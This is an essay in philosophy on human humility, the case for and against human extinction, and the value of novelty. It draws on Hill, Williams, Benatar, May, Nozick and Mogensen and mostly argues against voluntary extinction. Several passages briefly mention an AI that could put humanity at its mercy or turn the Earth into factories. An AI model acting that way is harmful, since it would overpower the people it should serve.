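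### The man who paved his garden

*Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments* (Hill, 1983) treats humility as a character trait. Hill describes a wealthy man who buys a house with flowers, grass and a huge old avocado tree. The man doesn't like looking after plants and wants more sun, so he cuts everything down and covers the yard with asphalt. Hill asks what sort of person would do that.

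Hill sets aside the usual objections by supposing that the benefits of destroying a garden or a forest equal the costs to people and animals. He also denies that plants have interests or rights. Many of us would still feel uneasy, and he thinks this is because of what the act shows about the person who does it. He compares this to a grandson who pretends to be devoted to his grandmother, inherits her money, and secretly spits on her grave. The grandson may harm nobody and violate no rights, but we would still think badly of him.

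The man with the asphalt may be self-important, which for Hill means judging everything by how it affects himself and the people he identifies with. Hill's extreme example is an emperor who considers his family, his officials and his country important only because they are his. To overcome this, a person has to learn to care about something for its own sake, and can practise by caring about trees and mountains. The man may also be unwilling to accept that he is a natural creature who grows, weakens and dies like other living things.

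Hill imagines a critic who has studied astronomy and biology and still regards forests as nothing more than resources. Hill claims that this attitude usually goes with a lack of humility, though he allows for exceptions. Conversely, a mountaineer can love the Alps and still treat his guides with contempt. Hill doesn't claim to refute the critic, because facts about nature don't prove that anyone ought to love it. Frasz (1993), in *Environmental Virtue Ethics*, thinks that connecting Hill's idea of humility with openness to the environment would explain it better. Hill (2006) later defended his approach against the charge that it is too human-centred.

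Humility of this kind doesn't require us to think that a tree matters as much as a person, and it gives us no reason to be indifferent to our own survival. Hill's critic says that if every sentient being were about to die, we might as well blow up the plants too. Hill replies that when people enjoy something, they normally come to cherish it and want it to survive without them. The same could be true of humanity. If someone had enjoyed music, jokes and friendship all his life but didn't care whether anyone would enjoy them after he died, we might well ask, as Hill does of people who destroy nature, what sort of person would be like that.

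### The jellyfish at the end of history

In Daniel Quinn's novel *Ishmael*, an anthropologist travels the Earth half a billion years ago and finds only one creature to interview, a blob floating near the shore. He asks for its people's creation myth. The creature is offended, because its people believe only what observation and logic support. It tells him how the universe began, how the solar system formed, and how life grew more complex until, at the story's proud climax, jellyfish appeared. It doesn't know what land is, and thinks the shore is the edge of the bowl that holds the sea.

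Most of what the jellyfish says about the past is true, but it mistakes the latest stage it knows about for the final one. We could be making the same mistake about human minds. If humanity lasts for another billion years, its first 300,000 years will be about 0.03% of its history, like the first nine days of an eighty-year life.

Without the asteroid, dinosaurs might still rule the Earth and creatures like us might never have evolved. Someone could draw the more radical conclusion that by trying so hard to preserve humanity, we might be preventing the evolution of some higher form of awareness. On this view, if such minds did follow us, perhaps we should count our disappearance as a success.

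But animals moved onto land and developed language without jellyfish dying out. The dinosaurs are a better example, since Klotz notes that mammals developed larger brains after the extinction, as they spread into the places the dinosaurs had left. Even so, this doesn't show that something better usually follows an extinction. Many successful lineages have not evolved larger brains, and some have evolved smaller ones. If we died out so that a greater mind could evolve, we would give up a good that exists for one that might never appear. Greater minds could also descend or learn from us, in which case our extinction would prevent them from existing.

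### Williams on taking our own side

In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams denies that there is a cosmic scale of importance on which humans could rank high or low. In the Renaissance, people believed that humanity mattered enormously, whether as the finest part of creation or as a fallen creature that God had to save. Some modern writers look at the size of the universe and conclude that we hardly matter at all. Williams thinks they still assume that there is a cosmic scale and have only moved us down it.

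On this view, we can give humans special consideration because they are more important to us, without claiming that they are more important to the universe. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how intelligent or self-aware they are.

Critics such as Peter Singer call this speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams sees two differences. First, when racists had to justify themselves, saying "he's black" was not enough, so they invented further reasons, such as false claims about intelligence. Saying "she's a human being" seems to be reason enough on its own. Second, a white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because black people can speak for themselves. Other animals can't take part in the argument, so the only question about them is how we should treat them.

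Williams tests whether loyalty to humanity makes sense by imagining that benevolent aliens arrive. They are fair-minded and far better than we are at running peaceful societies, and they have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to instability. They offer to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people would want to cooperate, and others would resist under the slogan "Defend humanity". The aliens might conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Williams thinks that people who want to overcome every human prejudice couldn't rule out that their reluctance to agree was itself a prejudice, and that the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

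The example shows that loyalty to our species makes sense as a moral idea. It also gives a reason to save humanity rather than an equally valuable species, which Frick's argument lacked. It shows less clearly how far this loyalty should go. A woman may save her own child before a stranger's, but she may not take the stranger's medicine to treat her own child's cold. Williams accepts that critics of speciesism are often right about particular ways we treat animals, and that group loyalty has often involved lies and violence.

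Williams also criticises the ideal observer that some utilitarians use to correct our sympathies. This observer takes in all suffering and cares about it equally. If we felt all that suffering for even a few seconds, Williams says, we would want to annihilate the planet. A utilitarian can reply that someone in unbearable pain is a poor judge of anything, and that a fair observer would also have to feel all the world's happiness.

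The course notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* raise a more basic objection. If Williams can say from a human point of view that humans matter more, his critics can say from the same point of view that they don't. Neither claim depends on a cosmic scale of value. This seems right, and it means that the absence of such a scale doesn't settle whether humans matter more. Palmblad (2026), in *The Inhuman Condition*, combines parts of both positions in what he calls ecological anthropocentrism. This view puts humans at the centre of morality without claiming that they are superior, and it treats care for the nonhuman world as part of being fully human.

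### Small, rare or alone

Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, thinks Williams dismisses worries about our cosmic importance too quickly. Kahane distinguishes a thing's value from its significance, which is how much attention it deserves given everything else in view. A stain on your suit may be worth worrying about on an ordinary morning, but not when you have just witnessed a terrible accident. The stain is just as bad as before, but it has become insignificant because something much worse has come into view.

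The question of our cosmic significance is how much attention we deserve when we consider everything in the universe. We can ask this even if the universe has no point of view and value depends on our attitudes. Even if pain is bad only because of human attitudes, we can still say that a prehistoric mammal's agony was bad, so we can also judge things far away in space.

The size of the universe is irrelevant in itself. Pain is just as bad in a large universe as in a small one, and few people would prefer a huge dung heap to a diamond. A great deal of other value in the universe would matter, because it would make our share of the total smaller. If our civilisation is worth 100 and there are 999,999 others just as good, we account for a millionth of the value in the universe. If we are alone, we may account for nearly all of it. Our civilisation is worth 100 in both cases, and adding a billion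 empty galaxies would change neither its value nor its share.

Kahane concludes that we might be immensely significant, but can't yet tell. The number of habitable planets doesn't settle it, because we don't know how often they produce civilisations. According to Scientific American, at least a few hundred million planets in the Milky Way may be habitable. If there are 300 million and one in a thousand produces a civilisation, our galaxy will have 300,000 civilisations. If the chance is one in three billion, the expected number is only 0.1, so we are probably alone in the galaxy. Nautilus' *Does Science Suggest Humans Have a Cosmic Role* argues that intelligence may be very rare, because many known planets are complicated in ways that seem to make it harder for intelligence to evolve.

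Practical Ethics' *Anybody Out There* (2016) links the importance of human extinction to whether we are alone in the universe. If we are, our extinction might end all value in the universe, but if intelligent life is common, it would be "no more than a sad footnote". It may be that small a loss to the universe's total value, but the people who died would lose just as much in either case.

Other civilisations could also change how much of the cosmic future depends on us. Suppose our future is worth 1,000, and that if we died out, others would settle the same stars and produce 900 of that value. Our extinction would then reduce total value by 100. A climate disaster that we survived, but that reduced the value of our future by 5, would be 5% as bad as extinction instead of 0.5%. *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* argues that discovering alien life should therefore make us focus less exclusively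 on extinction and more on avoiding collapse. This applies only to value that others can replace, which for a conservative like Cohen wouldn't include humanity itself.

### Humility and plans to fill the universe

Bostrom describes the resources of unsettled space as going to waste. He sounds rather like the man who saw his garden only as a place that could be sunnier and easier to look after. A person with Hill's kind of humility might want to leave some planets as they are, even if nobody lives on them, because she admires them or doesn't think everything exists for us to use. But people who build houses in a valley aren't necessarily arrogant, and wanting to share life and happiness is hardly self-important. Hill's question counts against the attitude that an unused star has no value, but it doesn't count against every plan to live near one.

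Taylor's view that all organisms have equal inherent worth seems to give us no reason to protect a lifeless planet, since only organisms have that worth, but it would give us some reason to protect a planet with microbes. What settlers brought with them would also matter, because a plan to spread human life might spread many more animals than people. If settlers took over planets where intelligent life might later evolve, they could also prevent some of the minds that Quinn invites us to imagine in his story.

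The possibility that our values are mistaken is mainly a reason to wait, because once settlers have spread across many light years, we may be unable to call them back. Suppose that settling space is worth 100 if we do it with good values and −50 if we do it with bad ones, and that our present values have a 70% chance of being good enough. Starting now has an expected value of 55 (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50). If a few thousand years of reflection would raise that chance to 90%, waiting would be worth 85. Bostrom's figures suggest that the delay itself would lose very little value. If dying out before we start is worth 0, we should still wait unless waiting adds more than about a 35% chance of extinction.

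This calculation doesn't support giving up on space forever. A permanent decision to stay on Earth would also depend on our present values, and our descendants might have good reason to regret it.

### What would change in practice

If humans don't always take priority, governments would have to consider nonhumans in decisions where they now ignore them. Sebo discusses such decisions in food, infrastructure and AI governance. A ministry deciding whether to approve an insecticide, for instance, would count the possible suffering of insects against approval, although it might still approve the insecticide to prevent a famine.

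Doubts about our values would lead us to prefer decisions that later people can reverse. Klotz would also have AI researchers and their funders explain why artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the flexible intelligence humans have, would be valuable, rather than assume it. Klotz thinks that even an AI whose goals matched ours could create new dangers by changing the world faster than it could predict the results. Building artificial general intelligence would not be banned, but those who want to build it would have to show that the risks are manageable.

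Restraint is harder to put into practice, because we may need our power to protect what we care about. Aeon's *Human dominance is a fact, not a debate* suggests that we should perhaps neither minimise our dominance nor embrace it. If we gave up rockets and telescopes, we couldn't stop an asteroid that would kill gorillas as well as us. It would make more sense to keep such abilities and limit how we use them. Limits can also do harm. Smith complains that Webb supports degrowth, a deliberate reduction in economic activity, without considering its effect on human welfare. A family that owns one light bulb has much less to give up than a family with three cars.

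If we may be an early stage in the history of minds, we should avoid closing off what could come later. We could protect other species, leave some worlds unsettled, and keep a record of what we have learned for whoever comes next. We would also have a strong reason to survive, since we are the only beings we know of who could do any of this on purpose.

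## Whether the harm humans do counts in favour of extinction

People who reject human superiority usually conclude that we should treat other living things better. Some go further and ask whether the world would be better off without us. Their argument has four premises:

1. Humans cause other beings immense suffering and death.
2. They will keep doing so for as long as they exist.
3. If humans died out, this harm would stop, and nothing as bad would take its place.
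4. The harm outweighs all the good that depends on our existence.

If all four are true, human extinction would improve the world.

The philosopher Todd May (2018), in *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, gives a cautious version of the argument. He asks only whether humanity's absence would be a tragedy, leaving aside how humanity might end and whether it deserves to. He answers that it would be, but might still be a good thing. He means tragedy in the theatrical sense, in which a character like King Lear does something badly wrong but keeps our sympathy. Humanity damages the climate, crowds out ecosystems and breeds animals for lives of misery, but it also brings reason, art and science into the world, and these would vanish with it.

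One might object that nobody would be left to miss art and science. May replies that we take them up because we think they are good, so the world would lose something good if they ended. He admits that this is a human judgement, but so is any answer to the question.

### Benatar's misanthropic argument

Benatar's best-known argument is that coming into existence is always bad for the person created. In *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*, Benatar (2015) appeals instead to the harm that person will do to others. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, we have a presumptive duty not to create new members of any species that causes vast amounts of pain, suffering and death. Humans are such a species, so we have a presumptive duty not to create more humans. A strong enough reason could override a presumptive duty.

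Benatar thinks we would readily accept the first premise if it concerned any other species. If people bred an animal as destructive as we are, we would condemn the breeders.

The duty might not apply to parents whose child would do enough good to make up for the harm. Benatar thinks this happens very rarely, if ever, and that parents could hardly know it in advance. He also refuses to count benefits to future generations, because those people would never exist if everyone obeyed the duty. But he does count the suffering of the animals the child would eat, even though most of them don't exist yet either, and farmers won't breed them if nobody is there to buy them. To be consistent, he has to hold that preventing bad lives matters and creating good ones doesn't, which is the procreation asymmetry again. Someone who thinks that good lives make the world better can count both the animals' suffering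 and the benefits to future people.

Smyth, in *Nothing Personal*, objects that the total harm a species does is a poor guide for a couple deciding whether to have one child. Their child would add almost nothing to the total, and Benatar doesn't explain why they should reason as if everyone would follow their example. But a tiny share of the total can still be a lot of harm. According to Big Think, Benatar holds each person responsible for the deaths of 27 animals a year, or about 1,690 in a lifetime. The number would be much lower for a lifelong vegan, although Benatar points out that vegans damage the environment too.

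The philosopher Andrea Sauchelli has since developed the duty not to procreate as a collective one. This makes the total harm more relevant, since together we could end it. It is harder to say what a collective duty requires of one couple when almost nobody else is doing their part.

### How much harm

The encyclopedia quotes these yearly totals from Benatar's chapter:

| Animals | Number per year |
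|---|---|
| Land animals killed for food | over 63 billion |
| Aquatic animals killed for food and other uses | about 103.6 billion |
| Sea animals caught unintentionally | 5 billion |
| Animals used in experiments | at least 115 million |

These figures are more than ten years old. The number of fish is especially uncertain, because fisheries mostly record their catch by weight. A million tonnes is ten billion fish if they weigh 100 grams each, but one billion if they weigh a kilogram.

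May summarises his 2024 book *Should We Go Extinct?* in *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*. He says that Americans slaughter about eight billion chickens, 130 million pigs and 32 million cows a year. He also says that the average American eats a whole cow every year, but 32 million cows among roughly 330 million people is about a tenth of a cow each. He expects other countries, especially India and China, to eat more meat.

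Mogensen cites a 2011 study of species loss by Barnosky and colleagues. Over the last 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have gone extinct at rates at least as high as those that caused the five great mass extinctions. If this continues, the losses could reach a similar scale in as little as 300 years. The philosopher Ian James Kidd notes in *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, a review of May's book in Daily Philosophy, that people still dispute the idea of a "sixth extinction".

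Benatar also counts the harms humans do to each other, from genocide to broken promises. But these harms already lower the welfare of the people who suffer them. If most people's lives are still worth living, as May believes, we can't subtract them again.

### Shakespeare and the chickens

May tests the fourth premise by asking how many people we should sacrifice to save Shakespeare's works from disappearing. He thinks even one innocent person would be too many. If there were a bomb in the Louvre, few of us would seriously consider saving the art instead of several visitors. May argues that if art is worth so little compared with human lives, it can't make up for the torment we inflict on animals, unless animals matter vastly less than we do.

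The Shakespeare example isn't a good measure of value, because it involves killing someone. We can refuse to kill one person to save five without thinking that five lives are worth less than one. The Louvre is a better test, since the rescuers only choose what to save. But it compares one museum's collection with several people, whereas extinction would end all art and science along with everyone who could enjoy them. May also leaves human happiness out of his essay. He includes it in his book, and he thinks most people's happiness outweighs their unhappiness over their lives.

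The comparison is closer than the death tolls suggest once we count happiness. About 98% of the animals in May's American figures are chickens, or 24 for each person every year. A chicken raised for meat lives for around six weeks, so about three of them are alive at any time for each American (24 × 6 ÷ 52 ≈ 2.8). We then have to ask whether the misery of three chickens outweighs everything good in one person's life. Many people will doubt that it does, and still think that cheap chicken is a terrible reason to make three animals miserable. Counting fish, laying hens and displaced wildlife would add to the harm, but it is hard to say by how much.

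Kidd recommends an approach that doesn't depend on comparing human and animal happiness. In *Animals and Misanthropy*, the philosopher David E. Cooper describes human failings such as greed and mindlessness and shows how deeply our ways of life depend on them. We can see that needless cruelty is wrong without such a comparison, but we need some comparison to conclude that the world would be better without us. Cooper rejects calls for extinction as nihilistic and unrealistic.

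### Whether the harm will continue

Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018), a reply to May, asks why we shouldn't just stop destroying the world. May agrees that we could do much less harm. He suggests cutting back on factory farming, with policies to help poor people who depend on cheap meat. He also wants to slow deforestation by slowing population growth, which he thinks is best done by improving women's education and jobs. In Literary Hub, he stresses that his claim is only that extinction *might* be better.

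Kidd doubts that we will change, because the suffering we cause animals has increased over time, despite local successes. He adds that even if the human population fell, it might grow again and restart the cycle.

Mogensen is less sure that the harm will continue. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, he points out that the near-universal rejection of slavery came fairly suddenly and recently, and that a similar revolution could happen in how we treat animals. But he observes that factory farming has survived decades of criticism from philosophers, because people have grown used to cheap meat.

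Reform has one large advantage over voluntary extinction: people would have to sacrifice much less. It would be far easier to persuade everyone to give up factory-farmed meat than to persuade everyone to give up having children. If people cared enough about animals to die out for their sake, they would presumably care enough to stop mistreating them, which would leave much less reason to die out.

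This doesn't refute May, because a world without humans could be better even if nobody could bring it about on purpose. But it suggests his argument is more useful as a reason to reform. May seems to use it that way, since he says asking whether we should exist makes the need for reform more urgent.

### Wild animals and wild places

If people disappeared, wild animals would move into the fields and suburbs we left behind. May expects animal suffering to fall sharply, but Mogensen warns in the interview with Qureshi that many wild animals may experience more suffering than enjoyment, because they spend so much of their lives hungry, sick or afraid of predators.

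Suppose that human lives are worth 50 in total and farm animals' lives −70, which adds up to −20. If humans died out, both values would become zero, but there would be more wild animals. If the extra animals' lives were worth 30, extinction would be better than survival by 50. If they were worth −30, survival would be better by 10, even though humans did more harm than good.

Wild animals' lives might also be only slightly good. If there were enough of them, a total utilitarian could still prefer a world full of wildlife to one with fewer animals and flourishing people. Mogensen suggests that someone who rejects the repugnant conclusion could favour the world with flourishing people, whose lives can contain autonomy and deep understanding. That might answer the complaint that humans displace wildlife, but not the complaint about factory farming, which creates terrible lives rather than preventing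 slightly good ones.

People who favour extinction for the sake of nature often value it in itself, rather than adding up welfare. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, believes that if everyone chose to stop having children, the biosphere would return to its former glory and other creatures would be free to live, evolve and perhaps die out in their own time. May describes a similar feeling in Literary Hub. Driving through the mountains of North Carolina one autumn, he felt at peace knowing that the leaves would go on turning after his death. The ecosystem seemed to him good in itself, even if nobody was there to appreciate it.

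The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* reviews a book by the critic Adam Kirsch about environmentalists who look forward to our extinction. Kirsch traces their outlook partly to the writer Bill McKibben, who argued in 1989 that no part of nature on Earth is still independent of human choices. Anyone who values that independence above all has a reason to want us gone, and reform can't fully remove it, because even kind and careful people would keep shaping the planet.

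Our disappearance wouldn't fully restore nature's independence either. The species we have wiped out would not return, and our influence on the climate would last for a very long time. A smaller human population that left large areas alone could give wild nature much of the freedom that Knight wants for it.

Concern for suffering and concern for nature can also lead to opposite conclusions. Efilists, who take their name from "life" spelled backwards, want to end all sentient life because animals suffer whether or not humans are around. Knight dismisses this as more human hubris. Benatar also considers it hubris, since nothing in our record suggests that we are good at reducing the world's suffering. But anyone who wants humans to die out so that nature can flourish has to accept that animals would go on suffering.

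If natural suffering is as widespread as Mogensen fears, our extinction would remove the only creatures who might do something about it. According to one review of Benatar's first book, *Better Never To Have Been*, *Homo sapiens* is the only species able to systematically prevent harm to the rest of the living world, despite how we treat animals now, and biotechnology will eventually abolish suffering. Kidd asks whether we should stay to repair at least some of the damage we have done. Someone who breaks a neighbour's fence ought to mend it, not just move away. Both replies depend on our willingness to act, and Kidd admits that we have been keener to cause damage than to repair it.

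### Whether humanity has lost its worth

In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it "now would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended", because the species that committed it "has lost its worthy status". His claim doesn't depend on adding up the harm humans do. In the opening of his essay, which Cafe Hayek (2024) reprints, he calls the murder of two thirds of Europe's Jews so momentous that we can't yet grasp its full significance.

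Nozick could mean that humanity deserves to die out, but his words don't require this. The word "special" suggests a milder reading, on which the end of humanity would still be a tragedy for the people who died, but the loss of humanity itself would no longer add to the tragedy. Mogensen proposes a reading along these lines, on which Nozick denies that it is still fitting to value humanity as conservatives value the Grand Canyon or the paintings of Fra Angelico, as something worth preserving in its own right. If Nozick is right, Frick's argument for preserving humanity fails, but the welfare of future people could still be a reason to want humanity to survive.

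An obvious objection is that guilt belongs to individuals, not to a species. The Nazis and those who helped them were guilty, but their victims and the people who hid them were also human, and nobody born since took part. It would be perverse to say that the victims' species deserves to go extinct because of what their murderers did.

This objection is weaker against the milder reading, because something can lose its worth without being guilty. A house where a murder took place, for example, may no longer seem worth keeping. But people sometimes preserve such places so that nobody forgets what happened there. Humanity's survival matters for the same reason, since nobody else we know of could remember its victims.

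It is also unclear why humanity would have lost its worth when it did. Benatar's list of mass killings includes the genocides of the Herero and the Armenians, and he says that Genghis Khan killed 11.1% of everyone then alive. If crimes like these destroy humanity's worth, humanity may have had none for centuries. If the actions of some people can destroy the worth of the whole species, others might also be able to restore it later.

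Mogensen thinks conservatism itself gives another reason to doubt humanity's worth. If species and ecosystems are valuable for their own sake, anyone who wants to conserve valuable things should be appalled by how many we have destroyed. Writers on AI risk warn that a far more intelligent agent could put us at its mercy, as other living things are now at ours. Mogensen notes that we are this kind of threat to the rest of life. New species may evolve to replace the lost ones, but this is little comfort to conservatives, who care about particular existing things.

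Conservatives therefore can't apply their principle only to humanity, but it doesn't follow that they should want humanity to end. If one painting in a museum were leaking acid onto the others, a curator who loved them all would try to seal or move it before she considered burning it. If nothing else worked, she might have to choose between that painting and the rest. Humans are nowhere near having tried every other way to reduce the harm they do.

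### How humanity might end

These arguments could support voluntary extinction at most, and none of them justifies killing. According to Crooked Timber's *Better Never to Have Been* (2008), Benatar sees a powerful moral reason to bring about human extinction, but only by permissible means such as choosing not to have children. May distinguishes existing people, who have much to lose by dying, from future people, who lose nothing if they never exist.

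Most efforts to prevent extinction target disasters rather than a voluntary end. May rules out nuclear war because it would devastate other creatures, and Mogensen says the same about an asteroid or an AI that turned the Earth into factories. Even someone who thought the world would be better without humans could want to prevent these disasters for the animals' sake.

An engineered pandemic is harder to dismiss in this way, because diseases rarely spread between distantly related species. A plague that killed every human being might leave most other animals unharmed. Mogensen notes that Ord attributes a fifth of this century's total existential risk to engineered pandemics. Even if May's argument persuades us, we should still stop such a plague, because it would kill billions of people. We wouldn't excuse a doctor who let a butcher die of pneumonia for the sake of the pigs, and letting everyone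 die for the sake of animals would be the same wrong on a far larger scale.

Humility about our rank makes May's argument more persuasive, because his fourth premise is much easier to accept if an animal's pain counts as much as a person's. But the argument also requires that the harm will continue and that nothing as bad would replace it. And if no species ranks above the others, humans don't rank below them either. Taylor remarks that the rest of the living world would probably greet our extinction with "Good riddance!", and May imagines a congress of animals condemning us. Gazelles would condemn lions too, but few of us would think this settled whether lions should exist. Lions have to kill other animals to survive, though, while most people could live well without factory farms.

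## Objections from those who prize change and novelty

Some people think a good world keeps producing new kinds of things, and that more of what already exists is no substitute. They therefore doubt that humanity should keep its place forever, even if we do no harm. If old forms must give way before new ones can arise, a humanity that lasted another billion years might prevent something more interesting from ever existing.

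Other people who love novelty object to humility instead. They see humanity as the best source of new things on Earth and fear that it would stop exploring and inventing if it learned to restrain itself. The two objections tend to conflict. A biologist who hopes for a burst of new life after we are gone might be glad if we lived modestly until then, but an engineer who wants to settle the galaxy needs humanity, or something that grew out of it, to survive.

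### New life after mass extinctions

Fossils give the biologist some support. Dinosaurs took over the planet after an earlier mass extinction, and The Conversation's *Mass extinctions made life on Earth more diverse and might again* notes that diversity has risen fastest immediately after such events. The asteroid that ended the dinosaurs' dominance also led to the rainforests of Central and South America. *Extinction at the end-Cretaceous and the origin of modern Neotropical rainforests* (Carvalho et al., 2021) examined more than 50,000 fossil pollen records and 6,000 leaves from Colombia. The forests had an open canopy before the impact, but those that grew afterwards had a closed canopy, several layers of vegetation and mostly flowering plants, like today's rainforests.

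The biologist Chris Thomas thinks something similar may be starting now. Mogensen quotes his claim in *Inheritors of the Earth* (2017) that diversity has risen after every fall in the history of life, and his suggestion that we may be "on the brink of a sixth major genesis of new life". In the University of York's *New book from York academic reveals how nature is fighting back* (2017), Thomas describes life on Earth as "a process, not a faded masterpiece". He doesn't deny that humans are driving species extinct, but he wants conservationists to appreciate the species that are arriving as much as they regret the losses.

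Thomas writes about wildlife, but someone could use his examples to argue that preserving humanity might prevent higher minds from evolving. If a person with Cohen's bias towards existing things had stopped the asteroid 66 million years ago, the Amazon rainforest as we know it would not exist.

We can be glad that something happened without thinking that anyone should have caused it. A woman whose grandparents met in a refugee camp may be glad they met, but she needn't approve of the war that drove them there, and she has no reason to start another. If an asteroid were heading for the Amazon today, few of us would welcome it for the sake of the forests that might grow there later. The rainforest was once new, but it now exists and is valuable, so Cohen's reason for keeping things applies to it too.

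The recovery was also slow. Carvalho and colleagues found that plant diversity fell by 45% and stayed low for about six million years, twenty times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Someone who takes a long enough view may not mind, since six million years is 0.6% of the billion years Parfit expected the Earth to remain habitable. But if life had failed to recover, nobody would have evolved to study the failure, so our records could make recovery look more certain than it was.

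Predicting what would follow humans in particular is even harder. Forests and large animals have returned after mass extinctions, but as far as we know only one species has ever developed science or written language. If we died out, a thousand new species of beetle might evolve, and there might never again be anyone able to study them. Whether that would be a good exchange depends on the kind of novelty we care about.

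### Whether humanity is in the way

The case for making room also assumes that humans reduce novelty, but Thomas's own evidence suggests that they may increase it. The house sparrow spread from central Asia with people, and in Italy it bred with the Spanish sparrow to produce a new species. Thomas argues that human activity may have raised the rate at which new species form to the highest level in the Earth's history. Mogensen adds that the animals and plants people harvest are changing more than three times as fast as normal. Someone who valued only new forms of life would therefore have some reason to want humans to survive.

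Handfield, by contrast, expects biodiversity to do much better once humans are gone. He and Thomas may partly be counting different things. Suppose two islands each have ten species found nowhere else. People carry each island's species to the other. Two of each island's original species then die out everywhere, and the other sixteen live on both islands. Each island now has six more species than before, but the world has four fewer. Thomas says humans have raised diversity in most places, which could be true even while the total number of species on Earth falls.

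We also have to distinguish variety from novelty. Handfield objects that if we valued variety for its own sake, we ought to bring back the dinosaurs, and he finds this absurd. A museum-keeper might disagree, since a living *Triceratops* would be wonderful to see. But reviving dinosaurs would add variety without adding any kind of animal that had never existed before, so someone who values novelty might be less interested in them than in a new kind of moss.

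New things can also be bad, such as new strains of influenza or the modern meat chicken, which breeders have developed to grow so fast that its legs may not support it. Fishing changes fish by removing the largest ones, so those that breed while small leave more offspring. This is part of the rapid change that Mogensen mentions, but few people would say that smaller cod make the world more valuable. A critic who thinks we should make way for something new would have to argue that it is likely to be good.

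Humans also produce novelty much faster than evolution does. Recorded music, photography and film are all less than 250 years old. If people survive, they will presumably invent new art forms, and their bodies and minds will go on evolving even if nobody tries to change them. So preserving humanity doesn't require keeping it as it is now. Cohen's bias doesn't require that either, because it only gives us a reason not to destroy valuable things, and we can add new ones without destroying the old.

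Space on Earth is limited. If wolves and wild cattle need the valley where people farm, keeping the farms may prevent new kinds of wolf or cattle from evolving. This is a good reason to leave large areas alone. It would be a reason for humanity to disappear only if humans could not share the land in a way that gave other species enough room.

Established things can also help produce new ones. Handfield discusses the philosopher Bryan Norton, who holds that encounters with nature can change our desires for the better. Someone who goes to the coast to shoot birds may come home wanting to watch them instead. If Norton is right, anyone who values change in people has a reason to keep old species. Handfield points out that this can't be a reason to keep humanity, because other animals don't become wiser by meeting us. Still, losing either people or the species they learn from would end a kind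 of change that Norton prizes.

### First achievements and repetitions

Hurka's single-peak principle makes the preference for novelty more precise. It holds that first achievements are the most valuable and that repetitions are worth less and less, but it doesn't specify how quickly the value falls. For example, if the first ascent of a mountain is worth 1, each later ascent might be worth half as much as the one before.

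| Ascent | Value | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Third | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Fourth | 0.125 | 1.875 |
| Tenth | about 0.002 | about 1.998 |

The total approaches 2 but never reaches it, because each ascent adds half of what is still missing. Climbing one mountain forever is worth no more than climbing two different mountains once each. Climbing ten mountains once each is worth 10, five times as much as climbing one of them forever.

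The total value of repeated ascents has a limit only if the value of each one falls fast enough. If the first ascent were worth 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, the value of each ascent would fall towards zero, but the total would grow without limit. It would grow very slowly, reaching about 7.5 after a thousand ascents and about 14.4 after a million. Climbing eight new mountains once each would still be worth more than climbing one mountain a thousand times, so variety matters a great deal whether or not the total has a limit.

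None of this makes it better for humanity to end. A tenth ascent still adds a very small amount of value, so even if people had already done everything they could do, another generation of repetition would make the total value slightly larger. If they still had one new thing to do, ending humanity would lose something worth as much as a first ascent.

Giving another species a chance might add many achievements worth 1, if they were entirely unlike ours. But a species that started from nothing would probably spend a long time proving Pythagoras's theorem and working out how the planets move, and these would be repetitions if "first" means first in the whole history of the world. A species that could learn from us would reach new achievements sooner. Hurka's principle therefore seems to favour having several kinds of minds at the same time, as long as there is room for them. If there were no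 room, and we had already achieved everything we could, it would favour a newcomer, and we would need some other reason to keep humanity, such as Frick's.

The argument changes if we care about average achievement, as in the example of Coppola's career. Handfield quotes Hurka's similar example of the boxer Muhammad Ali. Ali's last fights, against Larry Holmes and Trevor Berbick, would have been the high point of many boxers' careers, but many people think his career would have been better without them.

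The example is persuasive because the same man fought all the fights. Thousands of people have climbed Everest since Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay first did in 1953, but we don't think they have spoiled the first ascent. Averaging also gives strange results if each ascent is worth half as much as the one before. The average is then 1 after the first ascent, 0.75 after the second and about 0.47 after the fourth. Averaging therefore implies that it would have been best if nobody had climbed Everest again after the first ascent. That is hard to accept, and a similar conclusion about the whole of human history is even harder to accept.

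Hurka (1983) separately argues, in *Value and population size*, that adding people does more good when the population is small than when it is large. This would give us little reason to grow from ten billion people to eleven billion, but a strong reason not to let the population fall to zero.

Mogensen uses Achilles to show what an average view might recommend. Achilles can die young and famous at Troy or live a long and contented life at home. A perfectionist might similarly prefer a short and brilliant human history to a long and comfortable one. But Achilles chooses only for himself. If one generation chose an early and glorious end for humanity, it would also be choosing for younger people who might have been happy with long, quiet lives.

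### Valuing progress for itself

Someone may care less about any particular achievement than about whether things keep improving. Living standards, technology and knowledge have all advanced, and it might be good in itself for them to keep advancing. Handfield asks what this could mean. If progress is good because it makes people's lives better, it is part of welfare and we needn't count it separately.

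Valuing progress could instead mean thinking that a longer period of it is better than a shorter one. Handfield thinks this means valuing the rate of achievement more than achievement itself. In his example, one civilisation discovers 90 chemical elements over 9,000 years and another discovers 100 in a century. The first has a much longer period of progress, but it would be odd to prefer its history, since it learns less and takes ninety times as long. Similarly, a teacher who cared about improvement for its own sake would have a reason to hold back a clever pupil so that the pupil could keep improving for longer.

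Defenders of progress could object that people in the second civilisation enjoy one exciting century and then have no elements left to discover. Life may be better when there is still something to look forward to, and a slower civilisation spreads this pleasure among more generations. But Handfield would count this as welfare, because it concerns how well people's lives go. The objection also assumes that the second civilisation has nothing else to work on.

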